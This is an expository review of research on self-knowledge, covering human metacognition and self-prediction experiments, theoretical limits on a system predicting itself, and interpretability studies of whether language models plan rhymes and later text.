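The typists' reports matched what they saw on the screen. They took credit for words the program had corrected and accepted blame for errors it had inserted. But their typing slowed after errors they had actually made, even if the screen hid them, and did not slow after inserted errors. When Logan and Crump asked directly whether the computer had sometimes shown a correct word after a mistake, around 20% of the typists still had not noticed anything unusual, according to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*.

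Logan and Crump also ran versions in which typists judged every word just after typing it, and in one of these they told the typists beforehand what the program might do. Typists then became better at attributing inserted errors to the program, but still often took credit for its corrections.

Logan and Crump infer that typing involves two loops. An outer loop chooses the words and checks whether they look right on the screen, while an inner loop moves the fingers and checks the keystrokes. The slowing alone might have a simpler cause, because a fumbled keystroke could disturb the next few movements without any process detecting an error. Even so, the typists' nervous systems responded differently to real errors and inserted ones, and the typists made little use of this difference in their answers. An observer reading the screen would have given much the same answers. A system can therefore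 contain accurate information about its own action and still report on it as an outsider would.

### Monitoring and steering one's own thinking

Theories of deliberate thought also separate doing something from checking it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, which updates the model. Control is the flow of information down to the object level, which can start, stop or change the work. The object level has no model of the meta-level. The meta-level needs control to change the work and monitoring to get feedback on it.

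Suppose a student is learning French vocabulary. She decides how well she needs to know each word, guesses which words will be hard, and starts studying. After working on a word, she judges how well she knows it. If she isn't satisfied, she picks a method and keeps studying. Otherwise, she moves on to another word. Nelson and Leonesio found that people spend longer on items they expect to be hard. But when the researchers told college students to study each item until they were sure of getting 100% on a test, the students later recalled only 49% of the items.

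One likely reason is that the student judges too soon. A word she has just read is still in her short-term memory, so it comes to mind easily, but that is weak evidence that she will remember it next week. Nelson and Narens mention early results suggesting that a short delay makes the judgement more accurate, and Nelson and Dunlosky confirmed this in 1991. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of which items a person will recall, immediate judgements scored about 0.38 and delayed ones about 0.90. After a delay, though, the student can try to recall the word and see whether she succeeds. This is closer to taking the test early than to predicting the result, so the improvement does not have to come from better self-knowledge.

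Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through it, while a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to find out where it distorts. Nelson and Narens take the specialist's approach and treat people's reports about their own minds as data that need explaining. Even a distorted report can matter, because people act on what they believe about themselves. A student who wrongly feels sure of a word, for example, stops studying it.

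Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, argue that monitoring does not require a separate level, because thinking about oneself is ordinary reasoning about oneself. On their account, the mind cannot inspect its long-term memories or skills directly. It reasons about whatever reaches working memory, including signals such as "the search failed", memories of past actions, and comments from other people. They imagine a robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator and opens and closes the door for every item. When its instructor asks it to improve, it recalls what it did, notices that it keeps returning to the same situation, and learns to leave the door open.

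The robot corrects its skill from a record of its behaviour, much as the basketball player might from a video of her throws. If people work this way, they should judge themselves well where their records and signals are good, and poorly elsewhere. Laird and colleagues offer only worked examples, so their account has less direct support than the findings Nelson and Narens collected. But explaining those findings does not require a separate meta-level either.

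### A feeling of unease and a theory of oneself

Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, distinguishes two ways people monitor their own thinking. Model-free metacognition relies on a simple signal, such as a feeling of confidence or of being about to remember. Past experience has linked the signal to a mental action, such as slowing down or searching memory again. The brain stores a value for that action and retrieves it automatically. In model-based metacognition, a person can compare options by consulting an explicit theory of how their own mind works.

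A student who has often failed at trigonometry may feel uneasy when she sees a triangle, and slow down. She needs no belief about her own mind to do this. If a tutor has since fixed the problem, the unease may persist until enough new successes have changed it. Another student may think "I confuse sine and cosine when I hurry". She can use this belief to decide whether to check her work, ask for more time or write the definitions in the margin, and she can drop it once it stops being true. Only the second student has a self-model in any strong sense, although the first may do just as well on the test.

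These feelings can also mislead. Information that is easy to process tends to feel true, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* notes that a hurried answer can falsely seem correct because it came easily. Conway-Smith uses the term "naïve metacognition" for treating a feeling of certainty as proof of being right. But a chess master's intuitions can be quite reliable, because years of games have adjusted them.

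Conway-Smith's main proposal is that people get better at controlling their own minds in the same way that, on the standard psychological account, they learn to type or do arithmetic. A person learning to keep her attention on her breath first follows an instruction, slowly and with many lapses. With practice, noticing a lapse triggers the right response directly, and eventually she barely needs to think about it. Karmiloff-Smith's theory describes the opposite process, in which children start with skills they cannot describe and later become able to describe them. Both processes could occur, so a person who cannot explain a skill may never have had an explanation or may have lost it through practice.

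The thesis offers a theory and some exploratory computer models, but no new experiments. Conway-Smith uses the theory to interpret a puzzling result from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who found that people prone to self-consciousness were less likely to perform badly under pressure. Conway-Smith suggests that they may have practised controlling their anxiety so often that they now did it automatically. This explanation fits the theory, but Conway-Smith proposed it after the result was known, and acknowledges that later results have varied with the task and the level of skill.

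### Explaining one's own choices

People may consult a theory of their own minds when they appear to be looking inward. In their influential paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) propose that people usually explain their actions by judging which causes would be plausible. On this account, someone who gives the right explanation has applied a theory that happened to fit the case.

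In a well-known study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*.

Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour had changed without their noticing. Zimbardo and colleagues persuaded people to accept a second round of painful electric shocks. Those given a poor reason learned faster during the second round, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, apparently because they had come to find the shocks milder. Yet they did not report significantly less pain than people given a good reason. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people who wrote essays against their own opinions came to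 agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, while people in a control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know how closely people's reports tracked changes in their behaviour, but few of the studies they reviewed gave correlations. They wrote to the investigators, and only three could still supply the correlations. These were all close to zero, but the sample is small and possibly unrepresentative. Nisbett and Wilson also took the absence of correlations from the other papers as evidence that they were not positive, which is a weak inference.

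*Verbal Reports About Causal Influences on Social Judgments* (Nisbett and Bellows, 1977) compares people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses more directly. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a job and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied several facts about her, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Except for the intelligence ratings, their answers bore little relation to the facts' actual influence. The answers closely matched the guesses of observers who had not read the file and were only asked how much such facts would influence someone.

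Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this kind of test requires participants to report a difference they could not have observed. The researchers measured a fact's influence by comparing groups that had read different versions of the file, but each participant saw only one version. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests knowledge of the causes of a decision, and that people might still know the decision process itself. A shopper could know that she compared the pairs, thought the last one felt softest and chose it, without knowing that its position made it feel softer.

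This objection limits what the stocking study can prove about introspection, but it does not make people's explanations more trustworthy, because someone who asks "why did you choose that?" usually wants to know the cause. It also applies less well to an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2005 in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. On some trials they used sleight of hand to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they accepted the result in front of them as their own, as the typists did, and some justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

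### Predicting one's own behaviour

People use self-knowledge to predict their actions as well as to explain past choices, and researchers can check the predictions against behaviour. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students at Cornell University about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. 83% predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. After the sale, 43% said they had bought one. The students had overestimated their own buying by 40 percentage points and that of their peers by 13.

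In another of their studies, people predicted how much of a $5 payment they would donate to charity. On average, they predicted that they would give $2.44 and that others would give $1.83. People who actually faced the choice gave $1.53. Epley and Dunning also found that people used information about what others had done when predicting other people's behavior, but mostly ignored it when predicting their own. They seem to have relied on their good intentions, which outsiders could not see and which predicted their behavior poorly.

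These averages don't measure whether people can predict how they differ from one another. If every student donates one dollar less than she predicted, all the forecasts are wrong, but they still correctly rank the students by how much they give. In psychologists' terms, the forecasts are biased but have perfect discrimination. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning measured both bias and discrimination. People's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about peers, but correlated better with individual differences in behaviour. A person can therefore know something about how she differs from others and still be worse than an outsider at predicting how often she will do the right thing.

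Whether a person or her friends know her better also depends on the trait. In Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), 165 people rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. The participants then took a set of behavioural tests, and Vazire compared the ratings with the results. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. The participants, their friends and the strangers were about equally accurate on traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness.

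Vazire explains this by how visible a trait is and how much people want to have it. Anyone can see who talks a lot, but anxiety is easy to hide, so an anxious person has evidence that her friends lack. Intelligence is highly desirable, which gives people a reason to misjudge their own. If this is right, people judge their own anxiety better than others do because they have more evidence, and it is unclear whether they also use that evidence better. Privileged access in the sense used here would require people to beat an outsider who had the same evidence.

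### Do people read their own minds the way they read others'?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own minds better than other people's only because they have better evidence about themselves. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he claims that people know their own beliefs, decisions and intentions by interpreting themselves, with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. This faculty receives what a person perceives and imagines, including her inner speech, but has no direct access to her beliefs or decisions. When she hears herself think "I'll go to the bank", for example, she interprets those words as a decision to go to the bank. She does this so quickly that she seems to know her decision directly.

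Carruthers draws heavily on cases in which people explain themselves wrongly without realising that they are guessing. Some involve patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one case, researchers showed the instruction "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and started walking. When they asked why, the answer had to come from his left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people and had not received the instruction. He said he was going to get a Coke, and did not seem to feel that he was making anything up. If a false interpretation feels just like direct knowledge, we cannot conclude that ordinary self-knowledge is direct because it feels that way.

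The main reply is that people may use two methods. In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that people know what they currently believe and want through a simple monitoring mechanism, and that they turn to interpretation to explain why they did something. On this view, the shoppers and the split-brain patient were interpreting because the researchers asked them about causes, so their mistakes would not show that people also have to interpret themselves to know that they want a cup of tea.

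Carruthers objects that people who use two methods should notice some difference between them, or at least that the theory should predict when each one operates. The distinction between causes and current states gives Nichols and Stich a partial answer. They can also point out that people report their beliefs quickly, usually without considering their own behaviour. But speed is weak evidence for a monitoring mechanism. A person asked whether she believes that whales are mammals can think about whales, conclude that they are mammals and say yes, without first having to detect her belief.

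Studies by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt may be harder for Carruthers to explain. Participants carry a device that beeps at random and note what was in their minds just before each beep. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt found that about 22% of the samples included a specific thought with no words, images or other symbols. If these reports are accurate, the students knew what they were thinking without the kind of inner evidence that Carruthers's account depends on. Carruthers replies that they could have inferred the thought from what they were doing and looking at when the device beeped. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the researchers learned about the thoughts only from the students' reports.

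## What any system can and cannot predict about itself

People may misjudge themselves because they forget, pay too little attention or think wishfully, and a better-designed mind might avoid these errors. But some philosophers have argued that even a perfectly informed system could not fully predict its own behaviour. They are right about some cases, mainly those where the forecast influences the behaviour. Much useful self-prediction is still possible.

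### The contrarian machine

A beginner could program a machine that reads a forecast of whether it will switch on a lamp, then does the opposite. No forecast it reads can be right, even if the forecaster has the machine's complete design and unlimited computing power. The machine doesn't need free will to do this. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* considers what would happen if such a device met the intelligence that Laplace imagined, which knows the position and momentum of every particle and can therefore predict everything.

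Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the act. The forecast is right if P = A, but the machine makes A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy

P = not-P

which has no solution. More generally, if the act depends on the forecast through some rule f, a correct forecast has to solve P = f(P). An obedient machine, which always does what the forecast says, makes every forecast correct.

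The contrarian machine's behaviour is still knowable. Suppose the forecaster prints "off" whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. Anyone who knows this can work out that the lamp will come on. The forecaster can work it out too, but printing the answer would make it false. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the limit applies to forecasters whose forecasts are events in the same world as the act they predict. In practice a forecaster can often ignore its own influence, as an astronomer does when calculating Jupiter's orbit.

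The same problem arises if the forecaster is part of the machine, because a system that does the opposite of what it predicts cannot predict its own act correctly. The problem disappears if the forecast has no effect on the act. Researchers usually ask a language model for the forecast in one conversation and observe its behaviour in another, so the model does not read its forecast before it acts. However, training a model on its own record can change the behaviour it predicts.

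In 1950, Karl Popper tried to derive a limit on self-prediction from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He argued that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer doesn't have to attempt this question. It could respond with an error message, and it could easily predict that it would.

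### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists face a similar problem when they publish forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can often account for this effect.

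Suppose a student hears a forecast of how likely she is to miss a deadline, and works harder the worse the forecast sounds. Let p be the announced probability and g(p) the probability that she misses the deadline after hearing it. A correct forecast has to solve p = g(p). If g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, then

p = 0.9 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.9

p = 0.5625

Suppose a person hears a forecast of the probability that she will miss a deadline. A forecast of 0 would make her relax and miss it with probability 0.9, and a forecast of 1 would reduce that probability to 0.3. If the probability falls linearly between these two points, 0.5625 is the only forecast that remains accurate after she hears it.

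The forecaster could also find this number by trial. Announcing 0.5 produces a probability of 0.6, announcing 0.6 produces 0.54, and announcing 0.54 produces 0.576. Each result is closer to 0.5625 than the one before, because a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that this condition guarantees that only one forecast is correct.

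A correct forecast exists whenever g is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The difference g(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, because g(p) is a probability. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p, and that p is a correct forecast because g(p) = p. The contrarian machine has no correct forecast because its response jumps. If it acts when the forecast is below 0.5 and does not act otherwise, g(p) falls from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 without ever equalling p. If the machine instead tossed a fair coin to decide whether to act when the forecast was exactly 0.5, that forecast would be correct.

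*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomised forecasts can achieve a weaker kind of accuracy even when the response jumps. A forecaster facing the contrarian machine could announce 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The machine would act after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, so the average forecast would match how often it acts, but each forecast would be off by about a half. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

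Correct forecasts can also be uninformative for the opposite reason. If g(p) = p, whatever the forecaster announces comes true. A system that fulfils its own forecasts could have a perfect record without knowing anything about itself beforehand.

### A program can have its own description

A program can have a complete model of itself without containing an endless series of models within models, as the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows. For any computable procedure f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. This means that a programmer can write a program as if it already had its own complete text to work with, and a program that really does have its own text exists.

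An instruction in English can use the same trick:

*Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the entire text by using the quoted part as a template for the rest. The quoted part is shorter than the whole, so it does not have to contain itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own code this way a quine.

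A program can also run its own description. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a fixed number of steps, which the textbook author Nigel Cutland called "introspection". Without that limit, the simulation would reach the point at which the program starts simulating itself, start another simulation, and never finish.

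A person can have a complete description of a system without knowing everything the description implies. Suppose a programmer had a forecasting program that correctly predicted the yes-or-no output of every program. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own description, so she could write one that gives its description to the forecaster and then outputs the opposite of the prediction. The forecaster would be wrong about this program, so no program can predict the output of every program. Many programs are still easy to predict, including most of those that people write.

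### Does self-improvement need a complete self-description?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it has this kind of access to its own description. They draw on John von Neumann's theory that a machine can build only simpler machines unless its own complexity exceeds a certain level. The machine he designed to copy itself carried a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "introspection threshold" for self-improvement.

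Their theorem is narrower. It concerns complete self-modification, the ability to rewrite any part of one's own program in any way. It assumes that the system computes every change itself and that nobody supplies its code from outside. They conclude that such a system must store a description of its working parts, along with machinery that can read it.

In the proof, the system makes an edit that changes nothing and has to output its entire code, so it must be able to reproduce itself. This argument holds for a program that writes out a full successor, but a program that edits a file in place can change one line without reproducing the others. The theorem also assumes that the system can use its current code as data, which is already much of the self-access that the theorem is meant to prove necessary.

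A system may improve a great deal even if it can change only a few things about itself. The basketball player can correct her throw without a complete description of her nervous system, and reinforcement learning can improve a language model that has no access to its own weights. A system that can rewrite all of itself could still make itself worse. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture, but they prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the new program would reach a given standard of performance. Even a system with a complete description of itself would therefore sometimes have to test a change or guess.

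Zhang and colleagues say that current language models have not been shown to cross the threshold, but they present this as a judgment about the models' architecture that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. A model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window (the text it can take in at once), and a single forward pass can do only a limited kind of computation. These are serious obstacles to exact self-simulation, but Zhang and colleagues have not shown that improvement requires it.

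### Why a useful self-model is a summary

Even a system with a complete description of itself would gain little from simulating itself exactly. Suppose a chess program takes ten billion steps to choose a move. Simulating every step would take at least ten billion steps too, so the program could choose the move just as quickly without the simulation. There may be a shortcut to the same move, but then the program could use the shortcut to play. Exact simulation is useful mainly when acting would be dangerous or hard to undo, because the system can find out what it would do without doing it.

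The computation a language model needs for an exact answer rises steeply with the length of the reply. In the Bergen example, calculating the probability of the second word meant adding over two possible first words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possible first tokens and 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token replies. It could draft 100 replies and count how many have some property, which would usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of the true rate. It could skip the drafts and use almost no computation if it had a stored estimate, such as "I give in to pushback about 30% of the time in law".

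The estimate takes little computation because it leaves out nearly everything about the conversations it covers. "I drop my elbow" also leaves out nearly everything about a throw, but it picks out a part that the player can change. Abstraction makes a self-model practical to compute, and the best abstraction depends on the question. How often a model gives in to pressure is very useful for judging whether to trust it under pressure, but it doesn't help predict the second word of its next reply.

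A summary can also leave out something important. Zhang and colleagues consider giving an AI system a "self-card" that records its abilities and typical failures, but they warn that a system guided by the card could neglect important behaviour that the card omits. The children who placed every block at its geometric centre made a similar mistake, because their rule left out the hidden weights they could feel.

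### Predicting a choice while making it

Suppose Maya is choosing between soup and salad. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that while she is still deciding, she should not assign a probability, such as 70%, to ordering the soup, because it has no useful role in her decision. Levi called this view "deliberation crowds out prediction".

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) argues that a person should not assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them. Many theorists measure how strongly a person believes something by what she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose Maya is choosing between soup and salad and prefers soup, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders the soup. She can buy the ticket and then order the soup, so any price up to $10 is acceptable. If the price measures her belief, she is certain that she will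 order the soup. But then she no longer regards the salad as a real possibility, and she has nothing left to decide.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz had criticised this argument. Maya may be willing to buy the ticket and order soup as a package, but this does not show what she would pay for the ticket alone. If she has any doubt about ordering the soup, she might refuse to pay nearly $10. Levi replied that if soup is really an option, choosing it is enough to bring it about, which leaves no room for doubt. But the bet is a poor measure of Maya's belief because she controls the outcome. Theorists could stop using bets to measure such beliefs without concluding that she should not have them.

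Alan Hájek rejects Levi's view in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He points out that Maya usually has better evidence about her choice than other people do, because she knows her own inclinations. It would be odd if the waiter could think she will probably order soup but she could not. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that she is like a satnav recalculating a route. Her old forecast may still be in memory, but she has suspended it while she works out a new one. They accept that she can have a belief about what she will choose if the old forecast counts as one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a belief.

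Both sides also accept that people can predict choices they will make at other times. This kind of self-prediction helps someone decide whether to keep biscuits in the house, and most tests of language models require it.

### Knowing by intention and by evidence

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished two ways of knowing what one will do. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction from evidence, such as nausea. "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker can state without studying her past behaviour. Anscombe also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list does not match, the mistake is in what the man bought.

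A person's intention can help predict what she will do because she will try to carry it out, but it contains no information about how often she follows through. The Cornell students might have predicted their daffodil purchases better from a record of what they had done at earlier charity sales. A language model's statement "I would not give in to pushback" could likewise express a standard the model has learned to endorse, or it could be an estimate of how the model behaves. Researchers who compare the statement with the measured rate at which the model gives in are testing it as an estimate.

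The online essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* treats intentions as predictions that help to fulfil themselves. It defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when a system holds them. For example, when a person believes "I grab that glass of water", she grabs it. The belief "I will be hydrated" would also fit this definition, so the essay adds a condition to exclude the consequences of actions. The essay acknowledges that the theory has no full mathematical model yet.

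### Agents that predict their own actions

Theorists have developed mathematical models of agents that predict themselves and each other without contradiction. These agents cannot rely on direct simulation, because two programs that each simulate the other before acting will never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces simulation with a hypothetical device called an oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, possibly itself, will return 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

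Suppose a contrarian program asks the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 1 exactly when the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never return 1. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.5, which means the oracle answers at random and the program returns 1 half the time. As with the coin-tossing contrarian machine, there is now a correct probability, but it doesn't help predict what the program will return on a particular run.

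Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents which use such an oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ, so each chooses heads half the time. The proof shows that agents can predict one another without contradiction, but it doesn't provide a practical way to do so, since no ordinary computer could implement the full oracle.

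A theoretical agent called Self-AIXI uses self-prediction to reduce the work of planning. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and searches all possible sequences of its actions. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching every sequence. It considers each of the ten actions available now, uses its self-model to estimate what it would do next, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. That action then becomes new evidence for its self-model. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy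 they will eventually follow.

A wrong self-model can keep this kind of agent from improving. Suppose two steps would earn it a reward, but it wrongly expects to stop after the first. The first step then looks pointless, so the agent never takes it and never discovers that it would have continued. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's eventual optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. It proposes a version that sometimes acts at random and proves that this version eventually comes close to optimal. The random actions would give the agent a chance to discover mistakes in its self-model.

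*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use one model to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will therefore cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

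Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true world is among the possibilities these agents consider, they settle into an approximate equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. But *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) notes that this equilibrium does not require accurate beliefs about actions the agents never take. An agent could predict everything it does and still be wrong about what would happen if it did something else. For example, the agent that never takes the first step towards its reward could correctly predict each time that it won't.

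## Whether language models represent what they are about to write and recognise what they have written

The agents in these proofs can predict themselves because theorists gave them a self-model. Nobody deliberately builds one into a language model, so researchers have to look for one. Some examine the model's activations for information about text it has not written yet. Others show the model finished text and test whether it can tell which parts are its own.

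### Reading later text from earlier activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has settled on the length of its reply before writing the first word. She records the model's activations at the end of each of a thousand prompts, along with the length of each reply. She then trains a probe, a small program that predicts the length from the activations. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, the activations contained information about the length.

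*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) applied probes like this to properties of the whole response, including its length. A probe for length can also succeed because the model keeps a running count of what it has written. *LARFT* (2026) therefore probes at the first token of the reply to test whether the model has set the length in advance, and at the last token to test for this running count.

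A successful probe does not show that the model planned anything. "Explain the French Revolution" usually gets a longer reply than "What is the capital of France?", and a reader can predict this from the questions alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. Activations can also contain information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the later text changes too.

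Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if its representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

### Preparation or by-product

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers two reasons why activations might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes information now because it will be useful later. The "breadcrumbs" hypothesis is that what the model computes for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones. For example, a model that recognises a recipe can use this to choose the next word, and a probe can use the same information to predict that "flour" will appear later.

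Ordinary training allows pre-caching, because an error on a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions. The researchers blocked these adjustments, so each position learned only from the token right after it. A model that relies on preparation should make worse predictions when trained this way. They found little sign of preparation in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 and found that the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less than others to predictions up to five tokens ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for ordinary text.

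Ordinary text may not require much planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three large open-weight models as they continued passages from a general text collection. The probes predicted the token eight positions ahead about as well as guessing from token frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similarly short planning horizon in models trained on artificial grammars, but models trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps. Planning is more useful in path-finding because the correct first step can depend on the destination.

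### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Planning also helps in writing rhyming couplets, because the second line has to make sense and end on the right sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see when it had settled on "rabbit", they trained a second network to approximate its computations using 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

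The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and no longer built the line around a comparison. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also injected planned words into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

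Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then pushed the model's activations towards the edited description. The model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

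Studies of open-weight models differ on how common such plans are. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the activations at the last word of a new line. This changed the rhyme in every model. For example, one line ended "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

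Changing the rhyme this way does not prove that the model had a plan. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so a model that improvised would also end its line differently if researchers changed its representation of that word. Maar and colleagues therefore examined the words before the rhyme in the second line. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the ending. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards it. Lines written under the intervention led towards the new rhyme about as well.

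Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the line the model then wrote did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two lines, which may have hidden a small effect of the wording.

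Ma and Rui directly compared the effects of activations at the last word of the first line and at the line break. They ran a model on two versions of a poem, for example with first lines ending in "fright" and "fear". They copied activations at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the model switched rhymes.

| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
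|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that position. The others seem to attend to the word they have to rhyme with, which they can do at any point in the line. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another. Their results show that a probe can mislead by detecting information at a position where the model doesn't use it, though they used only five pairs of poems.

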